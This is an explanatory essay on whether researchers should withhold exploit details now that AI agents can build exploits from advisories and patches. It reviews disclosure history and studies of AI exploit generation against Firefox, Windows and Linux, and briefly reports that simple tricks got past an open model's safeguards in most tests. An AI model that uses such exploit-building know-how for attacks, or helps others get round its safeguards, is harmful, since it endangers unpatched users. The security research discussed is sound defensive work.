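# Should security researchers withhold exploit details now that AI can build exploits from advisories?

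## What does disclosing a vulnerability involve, and how did today's rules arise?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner never intended, such as crash, hand over files or run the outsider's program. The person who finds the mistake discloses it by telling the maker, who is usually the only one able to fix it, and the public, because users need to know there is a fix to install. Attackers also learn whatever the public learns, so security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about how much to publish and when. AI has reopened the argument. Melissa Hathaway writes that AI models can now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed, in an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

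### From discovery to an installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds that an image viewer never checks whether a file holds more data than the program has reserved room for, so the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning the software's maintainers don't know about it (people also use the word for a flaw that someone attacks before a fix exists). The researcher makes an image file that crashes the program and attaches it to a private report. That file is a proof of concept (PoC), which shows that someone can trigger the flaw. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Getting from a crash to control can take a lot more work.

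The private report starts the disclosure window, the time the finder gives the maintainers before publishing. If other companies ship the same code, the maintainers may warn some of them under an embargo, an agreement to say nothing until a set date. The maintainers then release a fix, or patch, with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The advisory usually identifies the flaw by its CVE number, which comes from a shared public catalogue of flaws.

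The flaw is now a one-day, or N-day, meaning that it is publicly known but remains open on every machine that lacks the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to the public and users having it installed. Tim Willis of Google Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, also describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that build the component into their own products have yet to ship it (Willis, 2025). Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack. When it is shorter than the patch gap, some users face attacks before they have the fix.

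### What a researcher can hold back

"Withholding details" can mean several things. A researcher can keep back:

- the fact that the flaw exists;
- the explanation of how it works;
- the code that exploits it, or the proof of concept;
- the tool that found the flaw or built the exploit.

Announcing only that a flaw exists helps attackers least. Google Project Zero (2019) reasons that all complex software contains flaws, so an attacker gains little from hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media server. Explaining the flaw helps both sides more, because defenders can judge how urgent it is and attackers learn where to look. Exploit code saves attackers work that may require rare skill. A tool also works on other flaws and remains useful after the patch.

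Researchers do not fully control what others learn about a flaw, because a patch can reveal details that the advisory leaves out. Once the patch is out, anyone can compare the software before and after it to work out what the flaw was, a technique called patch diffing.

### Bugtraq and the case for publicity

In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws normally reported them quietly. After 1988 many reported them to CERT, a new clearing house that verified reports, alerted the vendor and published once a fix existed. In a long defence of publication, the security technologist Schneier (2001) wrote that vendors had no reason to hurry, because nothing became public until they had a fix. By his account, many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

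From 1993, the Bugtraq mailing list offered another route, known as full disclosure. Subscribers could post everything they knew about a flaw, often with a PoC, without waiting for the vendor. Supporters expected publicity to get flaws fixed where private letters had failed, because a vendor would have to fix a flaw its customers had read about. Publishing flaws also helped hackers build careers. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, traces how hackers in the 1990s established themselves as employable security experts partly by negotiating these practices. The mailing list is running again; Bugtraq (2026) announced its return at the DEF CON hacker conference in August.

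Full disclosure soon gained wide acceptance, but it also had opponents. In ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Elias Levy of SecurityFocus said that over ten years it had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one. Marcus Ranum, a well-known critic, said that it was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", people who break into systems with tools that others wrote. CERT itself moved some way towards publication. CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would issue public notes on less serious flaws alongside its advisories on serious ones. By Schneier's account, it was giving vendors 45 days before publication in 2001.

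### "Information anarchy"

Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, sharply criticized full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, after a year of destructive worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The essay named five: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each used a flaw for which someone had already published step-by-step exploit instructions. The worms used the published techniques, and some copied the file names and exploit code exactly.

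Culp then rejected each benefit that supporters claimed for publication. He argued that administrators can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as people take aspirin without knowing what causes a headache. He also argued that publicity had not led users to act, since few had applied the patches that were available up to a year before the worms struck. Vendors, he said, would find other ways to protect their customers if openness always led to attacks. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish which products the flaw affects, what damage it allows and how to guard against it. He thought it acceptable to build a diagnostic tool only if legitimate administrators alone could use it. Culp admitted that clever criminals would still write worms, but he wanted to stop novices from doing so.

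Schneier replied the next month by proposing to measure the problem as a "window of exposure", the area under a graph of a flaw's danger over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, then jumps when someone writes a tool that automates the attack, because attackers then need no skill. It falls after the patch is released but never to zero, since many machines don't get the update. Both camps want to shrink the area, supporters of secrecy by limiting how high the danger rises and supporters of disclosure by shortening the time it lasts.

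He thought secrecy would fail for two reasons. First, it assumes that the researcher found the flaw before anyone else, when attackers may have known of it for months or years. (Rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds a flaw that has been kept private, also undermines secrecy.) Second, he argued that vendors respond only to proof. A vendor can deny that a flaw is real if the report is vague, or call it theoretical if the report gives technical details but no code. Niels Ferguson found a weakness in Intel's HDCP video encryption and withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical, and buyers could not judge who was right. Demonstration code also lets outsiders check that a patch works.

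The two men disagreed less than their language suggested. Schneier wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice, opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, and called it irresponsible, "and possibly criminal", to distribute easy-to-use exploits. They still disagreed about explanations, demonstration code, and tools that could help both attackers and defenders. Schneier leaned towards releasing these, pointing out that people had vilified Dan Farmer for writing the scanner SATAN, but administrators now bought similar products.

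Neither Culp nor Schneier proved his case. Culp showed that worm writers copied published code, which is good evidence that publication made their work easier, but he could not show how many worms would have appeared without it. His point about unused patches weakens the hope that publicity makes users update, but it doesn't address Schneier's main claim, that publicity makes vendors write patches. Schneier supported that claim by citing the industry's changed behaviour over about eight years, but he gave no figures.

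### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day deadline

Microsoft followed the essay with a plan for an industry standard on reporting and handling flaws, and proposed 30 days of secrecy. The plan drew both criticism and praise, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001). Such efforts grew into coordinated disclosure, formerly called "responsible disclosure", in which the finder tells the maintainers privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The practice has since entered European Union law, where *Article 12 Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database* requires each member state to name a response team to act as a trusted intermediary between finder and manufacturer.

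This left open who sets the publication date. Google's researchers let vendors choose it for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore adopted a deadline of 90 days after reporting a vulnerability to the vendor. If the vendor had no fix by then, the team published anyway. From 2015, it allowed 14 more days if the vendor was about to release a fix.

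Google Project Zero defends the seemingly reckless practice of publishing flaws that have no fix. It argues that its reports usually cover only one link in the chain of flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone able to build the rest could find or obtain another flaw just as useful. On this account, the work of building the rest of the chain protects users, so the argument holds only while that work stays difficult.

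Vendors mostly met the deadline. Of the 2,131 flaws subject to it up to July 2025, the team published 95 (about 4.5%) without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures and there is no comparison group, so we can't separate the deadline's effect from a general improvement in the industry. Still, they are better evidence than either side had in 2001. Google also made exceptions, such as allowing 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws.

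The timing of technical details took longer to settle. Willis (2020) announced that, for reports from January 2020 onward, the team would withhold everything until day 90, even if the vendor fixed the flaw on day 20. The team hoped vendors would patch early to give users time to update. Willis (2021) conceded that patches had not come noticeably faster, and that vendors still worried about exploits appearing before most users had updated. The new "90+30" rule still gave vendors 90 days to write a patch. If they met that deadline, the team withheld technical details for 30 days after the fix. Vendors had seven days instead of 90 to patch flaws already under attack.

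Willis called the delay "a slight regression" and said it would make it harder for defenders to assess their risk, decide which patches to install first, test whether a patch works, look for similar flaws and write rules for detecting attacks. He still believed that publication did more good than harm, and presented the 30 days partly as a way to end a dispute that was hindering work with vendors. The demonstration code at issue was often not ready to use in an attack. The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* (2021) described it as "nerfed", or deliberately weakened.

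China made withholding a legal duty in the same year. According to Duan and Xie (2021) in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker acts on it, unless they go through a joint assessment and the authorities, and they may not publish tools made specifically for attacks. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the ban on tools as covering PoC code.

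### The 2008 experiment on patches

A 30-day delay in publishing details does little to stop an attacker who can get them from the patch. Google Project Zero concedes that some attackers can do this quickly. People had long done patch diffing, which compares a program before and after a patch, by hand. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and other academics tested whether a computer could go on to produce the attack. They started from the fact that programmers usually fix input-handling flaws by adding a check that rejects bad input. The new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it.

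Call the old program P and the patched one P′. The goal is an input x that makes P break a safety rule while P′ handles x safely. The method had four steps:

1. An off-the-shelf tool compares the two compiled programs and lists the checks that appear only in P′.
2. The system writes a formula describing inputs that reach a new check and fail it.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, produces a candidate input.
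4. The system runs P on the candidate and watches whether P breaks the safety rule.

In the paper's toy example, a program takes a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. Because 32-bit numbers wrap round to zero after 2³² − 1, the three largest inputs give a tiny sum s, and the program reserves too little memory. The patch adds a check that s > input. For even inputs, the formula for failing this check is s = input + 2 (mod 2³²) and not (s > input), whose only solution is input = 2³² − 2.

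Real programs can reach a check by many routes. Analyzing a single recorded run was quick, but for two of the five Microsoft programs, no input that followed the recorded route could fail the check. Analyzing every route at once made the solver run out of memory on the same two programs. Combining the two approaches worked. The table gives the fastest successful method for each program, with times in seconds.

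| Flawed component | Effect of the generated input | Comparing versions | Generating the input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory routine reachable from Internet Explorer | Crash; control after repeated attempts | 372 | 6 | 378 |
| Web server filter (ASP.NET) | Reads protected files | 17 | 12 | 28 |
| Network protocol handler (IGMP) | Freezes the system | 157 | 29 | 186 |
| Windows graphics (GDI) | Crash; control after repeated attempts | 109 | 10 | 119 |
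| PNG image handling | Crash; control after repeated attempts | 27 | 104 | 131 |

Brumley and colleagues knew of no public exploit for the web filter, the network handler or the PNG flaw. An attacker with their system would have needed only the patch to build one.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected to the paper's use of "exploit" for any input that breaks a safety rule. Many such inputs are only proofs of concept. The security firm wrote that turning a patch into a working attack takes many steps, and that the system automated one of them in certain cases. This criticism is largely fair. The timings cover the first successful input, which for three of the programs caused a crash, and the researchers confirmed two of the five results by hand. The method also needed a patch that adds a check, so it could not handle a fix that simply enlarged the reserved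 memory. But the file-reading result was already a useful attack, and in all five cases the system itself found an input that triggers the flaw.

The paper's conclusion was about patches rather than advisories. Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80% of the machines that checked for a patch, so whoever received it first could attack the rest before they could download it. The paper discusses three remedies. Vendors could disguise the changes in a patch, though better comparison tools might still find them. They could send the patch encrypted and broadcast a short key later, but until then users would have a fix they could not apply. Or they could distribute patches faster through peer-to-peer networks, which would not help machines that are switched off. Disguise and encryption do not help an open-source project that publishes its changes as readable code. Google Project Zero regards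 a public source patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when nothing marks it as a security fix.

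## How well can AI turn an advisory or a patch into a working exploit?

The 2008 system worked only on some kinds of patch and often produced only a crash. Language models can read an advisory as easily as code, so in principle they could work without the patch and produce a working exploit more often. Researchers have been testing this since 2024.

### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

For an early test, described in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) collected 15 one-day flaws that they could reproduce on isolated machines. All were in open-source software, and most were in web applications. They then wrote a 91-line agent, a program that lets a language model use tools and react to the results. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, could search and browse the web, run commands and write files.

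GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions. A flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked; 40% of individual attempts did. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Each attempt cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. That may well be true of GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. If the description merely told GPT-4 where to look, the agent should have done better on flaws it had already located. The sample is very small, and looking for the flaw may have used up the limited amount of text the model could process at once. But a description also gives an agent terms to search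 for online.

### Did the agent copy published exploits?

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, based his critique on that web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long, through links in the flaws' entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. He argued that GPT-4 had probably fetched and adapted other people's work, which would make it a clever scanner but not an exploit writer. He also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public PoCs include.

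The paper supports his premise. Fang and colleagues list web search among the agent's tools, and they don't report blocking any pages or checking which ones the agent read. They note that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it exploited nine of those 11. The model probably hadn't memorized those attacks, but it could still have looked them up.

Rohlf showed that the exploits were within the agent's reach, but he had no record of the agent using them. By his own count, at least two of the 13 successes involved flaws for which he had found no public exploit. The study therefore shows that in 2024 an agent could turn a public description into a working attack on ordinary web software, perhaps using someone else's code. That possibility matters for the argument about withholding, because if GPT-4 was copying, keeping exploit code private would have stopped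 most of its attacks.

The UIUC group also studied the harder task of attacking flaws without a description. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier designs on 14 real flaws.

### CVE-Genie: what happens when nobody has published a PoC

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which about half of the flaws had no PoC in the advisory. The system it describes, CVE-Genie, starts from a CVE entry and collects the source code, the advisory and the patch. Its agents then install the vulnerable version and write an exploit, along with a script that checks whether the exploit works. Separate "critic" agents check for cheating, such as attacking a mock-up instead of the real program. The main models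 were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. People have needed far longer for similar work. Ullah and colleagues cite a project in which experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux.

According to the paper, 231 of the 428 flaws the system reproduced (54%) had no public PoC, so the lack of one didn't stop it. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, the share was lower, at 117 of 295 (40%). Within those types, the system reproduced 56% of the flaws that had a public PoC (178 of 319) and 43% of those that had none (117 of 271). The two groups may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much a PoC helps an attacker.

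Ullah and colleagues also took 15 flaws that CVE-Genie reproduced reliably and removed parts of the information.

| Information removed | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| Advisory, including any PoC | 11 of 15 |
| Patch | 10 of 15 |
| Everything except the short CVE description | 9 of 15 |

These were deliberately easy flaws, and the agents always had the source code of the vulnerable version. In a separate case study of a flaw in a Python library, the agents had no advisory but worked out the attack from a test that the developer had published with the patch to catch the flaw if it returned. A maintainer who leaves a PoC out of the advisory can therefore still reveal most of it in the tests.

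The paper uses "exploit" loosely. Some of its results, including the one for the Python library, are proofs of concept that only crash a program. CVE-Genie also did much worse on some kinds of software, reproducing 163 of 224 flaws in libraries and frameworks but only six of 34 in desktop applications.

### From a patch to control of the machine

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested several of the company's models on recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had no internet access, so Rohlf's objection does not apply. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, and for the next best, Opus 4.8.

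| | Firefox JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| What the model received | The changes to the source code, the component's name, a severity rating, and builds from before and after the fix | Compiled files from before and after the fix, a list of differences, a rough reconstruction of the old source code, and the advisory |
| What counted as a PoC | A crash on the unpatched build only | A crash of the whole system |
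| What counted as an exploit | Reading a secret file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, on the unpatched build only | Turning a user with few rights into one with full control |
| Mythos Preview | 14 PoCs (first in 12 minutes), 8 exploits | 18 PoCs (first in 31 minutes), 8 exploits |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 PoCs, 2 exploits | 15 PoCs, no exploits |

The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours in total. The researchers had stripped the developers' tests from the Firefox patches, which removed the shortcut that CVE-Genie's agents used. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

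The Windows test starts by comparing compiled programs, as the 2008 experiment did. But Mythos Preview also carried out the later steps that Errata Security had found missing in 2008, and went from the patch to full control in eight of 21 cases.

Updates take much longer than this to reach users. For the Firefox flaws, the fix had typically been public for 19 days before Mozilla, the browser's maker, released a version containing it. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used Microsoft's Autopatch service for comparison. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

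The results also cast doubt on Microsoft's exploitability ratings, which administrators use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview built proofs of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for at least one in the "unlikely" group.

Xiao and colleagues timed the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so a typical attempt would take longer. The JavaScript engine ran outside the browser, without the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic was testing its own models, and it had switched off the safeguards on the ones it sells to the public.

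### An open-weight model against Firefox

The research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The Chinese company Z.ai released the model in August. Mozilla publishes the source code of its fixes before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. GLM 5.3 received a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it had to identify which changes fixed security flaws without further help.

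To succeed, GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. It did this against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The test was more realistic than Anthropic's because the attack had to work on the whole browser.

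In one attempt, the model used a published fix to gain control of memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. The six successes are not independent results. Against the most recent versions, every successful attack also needed the same second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. It is unknown whether GLM 5.3 could break into that version, though the researchers expect it to be harder.

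Google Project Zero's defence of its deadline depends on the rest of an attack chain being hard to build. On Firefox, GLM 5.3 built the rest of the chain and found a missing link itself. On Google's Chrome, it made no progress after about $100,000 of computing, so the argument may still hold for some software. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into that failure, since better prompts or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

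Open models have followed closely behind closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM 5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that two slightly older open models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

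Safeguards did little to restrict GLM 5.3. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI got no refusals from any company offering the model, although it described the work as a security exercise. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple tricks got round the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

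The most capable models no longer need a disclosure to build an exploit. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which one of the company's models found 948 new flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take control of a machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for all of them, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. That cost includes finding the flaw, which GPT-4 had failed to do in 10 of 15 cases. The two tests are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's agents could look for any flaw in the kernel, while GPT-4 had to find particular ones.

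### Work the tests did not cover

The low prices leave out a lot of preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, and the $1,000 per version covers only the attacks it ran after this preparation. Part of the total paid for realistically recreating the conditions of each release day offline, which a real attacker might not need to do. CVE-Genie had to do its own set-up and often failed at it. In about two-fifths of the cases where it ran out of money, its agents were still trying to install the vulnerable program.

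A real attacker also has to find machines that run the flawed version, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues mention these steps but did not test them. Epoch AI's attack delivered the exploit through a web page, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it. These steps take time and money, so producing an exploit in an hour in a test does not mean that attacks begin an hour after a patch.

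The evidence is also much stronger for patches than for advisories. Anthropic's Firefox test left out the advisory, its Windows test supplied both the advisory and the patch, and Epoch AI's model worked from published fixes. The evidence that AI can build an exploit from a description without a patch comes from the disputed UIUC study and from CVE-Genie's nine successes on 15 easy flaws, where the agents also had the source code. The newest models would probably do better, but none of these studies tested them without a patch.

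### Should researchers release their agents, prompts and exploits?

Researchers who build such systems must also decide what to disclose. Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts. They agreed, but offered the prompts on request. Rohlf objected, arguing that releasing the material would put nobody at risk, that attackers probably had similar tools already, and that withholding it only kept defenders from learning what they needed to know.

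His own dispute with the paper illustrates the drawback of secrecy. A log of the pages GPT-4 visited would probably have shown whether it copied the exploits, but the researchers did not publish one. The benefit of the secrecy is less clear, since a competent programmer could rebuild a 91-line agent from the paper's description. There may have been more reason to withhold the prompt, which Fang and colleagues suspected was the main reason their agent did better than another group's. If they were right, the prompt would have helped attackers, but other researchers also needed it to check the result.

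Ullah and colleagues, by contrast, released almost everything, including CVE-Genie's code, its exploits and the full logs of its runs. Defenders can use these to test scanners, check patches and write rules for detecting attacks. The researchers accept that attackers could use the system too, but say they included only flaws with a public patch, which "prevents the attackers from using" the exploits. This is too optimistic, because a public patch does not protect a machine that hasn't installed it. The researchers also hope the logs will help people train open models to do this work, and those models would be just as useful to attackers.

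Anthropic described its set-up and grading in detail, but its article includes no prompts or exploit code. It used only Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. It had also limited access to Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start, which made the results hard for outsiders to check. By September, about five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano and colleagues were writing that models with similar abilities had arrived.

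Epoch AI waited to publish its results until Mozilla had released a fix for the previously unpublished flaw, and its summary only outlines the attack. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, so Epoch AI could not restrict access to the model. Other researchers can run it themselves, though they may have to repeat much of the expensive preparation.

Checking a research result often requires less detail than an attacker would want. Anthropic cut off internet access to prevent copying, and readers can follow that reasoning without seeing any exploits. Researchers could also publish a list of the pages an agent visited, or let an outside group rerun the test in private. The case for releasing an agent's code is stronger when defenders can run it on their own systems, as they can with CVE-Genie. Releasing exploits for recent flaws is the hardest to justify, because attackers can use them immediately on any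 unpatched machine.

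## Does withholding exploit details slow attackers more than it hinders defenders?

Keeping a proof-of-concept exploit private delays an attacker by at most the time it takes to build one. The delay helps users only if they install the patch in the meantime, so its value depends on how quickly attackers build exploits and how quickly users patch.

### A worked example

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 0, an organization finishes installing it on day D, and an attacker needs T days to build an exploit without the researcher's help. If the researcher publishes an exploit along with the patch, the attacker has D days to use it. If the researcher withholds it, the attacker has D − T days, or none if T is longer than D. Withholding therefore shortens the organization's exposure by T days or D days, whichever is smaller.

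For an organization that uses Microsoft's Autopatch, D is 11 because the service forces restarts on day 11. This ignores stragglers. A second organization takes 60 days. The table compares three attackers: one who needs 30 days to build an exploit, one whose AI needs less than a day (counted as a full day), and one who cannot build an exploit.

| Attacker | Patching finished | Days exposed if published | Days exposed if withheld | Days saved |
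|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 30 days | Day 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Needs 30 days | Day 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Has AI, needs 1 day | Day 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Has AI, needs 1 day | Day 60 | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Cannot build one | Day 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Cannot build one | Day 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Withholding exploit details completely protects the organization that patches quickly from an attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit without them, and it halves the slower organization's exposure. It shortens each organization's exposure by a day at most if the attacker uses AI.

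Even these figures overstate the benefit of withholding. They rest on the assumptions that published code works as an attack immediately, though a PoC often needs more work, and that withheld code stays private for good. Under Google Project Zero's 30-day delay, an attacker who depends on other people's code would be too late to attack the fast organization but would have 30 days to attack the slow one.

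Publishing exploit details can also speed up patching. If it leads an organization to finish k days sooner, the organization is exposed for D − k days, compared with D − T days if the details are withheld (as long as T is less than D). Publication is then better whenever k is greater than T. Against the attacker with AI, the organization needs to finish only a little over a day sooner. Against the 30-day attacker, the slow organization would have to finish more than 30 days sooner, and publication cannot help the fast one, which would have been safe anyway.

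Withholding exploit details still stops people who can only run code that others wrote and lack the money or skill to set up an AI agent. It also slows more capable attackers when a flaw is too hard for their AI to exploit, as most of the Windows flaws were in Anthropic's test. It does nothing against someone who found the flaw before the patch came out.

### What time-to-exploit figures leave out

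Security companies publish averages for how fast attackers exploit vulnerabilities. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) cites a mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days from the M-Trends report by Mandiant, Google's security company.

The mean time from disclosure to attack can fall below zero only if the data include zero-days, but very few can be enough. If attackers hit four flaws two days after disclosure and a fifth 43 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although four of the five attacks followed publication. Publication cannot have caused the attack that preceded it. Amazon's decoy servers, for example, caught attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's networking products before anyone had disclosed it, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*.

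The averages also leave out the flaws that nobody attacks, which are nearly all of them. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. That is roughly 1,400 of the more than 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November. The share has barely moved while the total has more than doubled, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has about doubled too. AI might have caused this by helping attackers write exploits or, just as plausibly, by finding more flaws for people to attack.

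Records of attacks on a single flaw before and after a PoC appeared are more useful. The security site rfxn kept a journal of attacks on a 2026 flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting. Attackers probed quietly for 17 days before the vendor disclosed the flaw and someone published a PoC. Attacks then surged for 72 hours. The PoC didn't start the attacks, but it probably brought in many more attackers. The disclosure came too close to the PoC for us to separate their effects using the journal.

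### The defenders' case for details

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, argues that well-funded attackers will build an exploit for any valuable flaw whether or not researchers publish one. Without proof-of-concept code, he says, defenders cannot test whether their tools detect the attack or whether their protections stop it. He adds that AI also helps defenders, since a security vendor can give a model new proof-of-concept code and get detection rules within seconds.

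A related complaint concerns silent patches, which vendors release without an advisory or CVE number. SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers* argues that most people who compare a program's old and new versions have a reason to attack it, and that "given enough prompt engineering, all patches are advisories." Administrators with a long queue of patches have no time to compare versions and need some sign of which patches are urgent. Even the vendor's own engineers may reintroduce the flaw because nobody told them about it.

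It allows two exceptions. A company that hosts its own software can fix every copy before explaining the flaw, because its customers have nothing to install. The explanation can also wait a few days to a couple of weeks if a product has a small user base and automatic updates. In the worked example's terms, D is close to zero in both cases and k cannot be large, so the delay hinders defenders very little.

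The column's argument is stronger for advisories than for exploit code. An administrator deciding what to patch first needs to know how severe a flaw is, what it affects and whether attackers are using it, and an advisory can cover this without a proof-of-concept exploit. People who write detection rules or test fixes need more detail, but a vendor could give it to them privately. That would leave out independent researchers and small firms, and sharing the details with more people would make a leak more likely.

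McKee opens with a case that counts against his own position. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof-of-concept exploit for React2Shell, a critical flaw in React Server Components, which many websites run on their servers, to target more than 50 organizations within hours. McKee concedes that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand, and that this makes attacks more likely, but he argues that secret attacks by skilled groups are worse. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how many of those organizations would have escaped if nobody had published the code, or how many others avoided a break-in because defenders had it.

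### When a hint is enough

Withholding a proof-of-concept exploit slows attackers only if they can't easily produce one themselves. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found this summer that AI agents could do so for a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web traffic. In a passage that Schneier quotes, he writes that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch.

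InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) presents Madhavapeddy's conclusion as a general one, that agents can now build working exploits from public clues, which weakens embargoes. The case is suggestive, but it involves one flaw in one library, and Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers would. Still, it undermines Google Project Zero's view that an attacker gains little from learning that a flaw exists. If a rumour is enough to guide an agent's search, T starts when the rumour spreads. An attacker could then finish the exploit before the patch is out, and keeping the PoC private would not help.

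### PHP2Shell: ten weeks of secrecy

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in October 2026. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. The security firm Calif then built working exploits with help from AI.

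Calif found this type of flaw on August 11 while working in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz and OpenAI each found it independently within weeks. An attacker could have done the same, which should worry anyone relying on secrecy.

The secrecy was meant to give the maintainers time to finish the fix for one of the flaws and get it to the largest web hosts before the public release, planned for October 22. The fix touched 390 files, and the maintainers did not finish it until October 18, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

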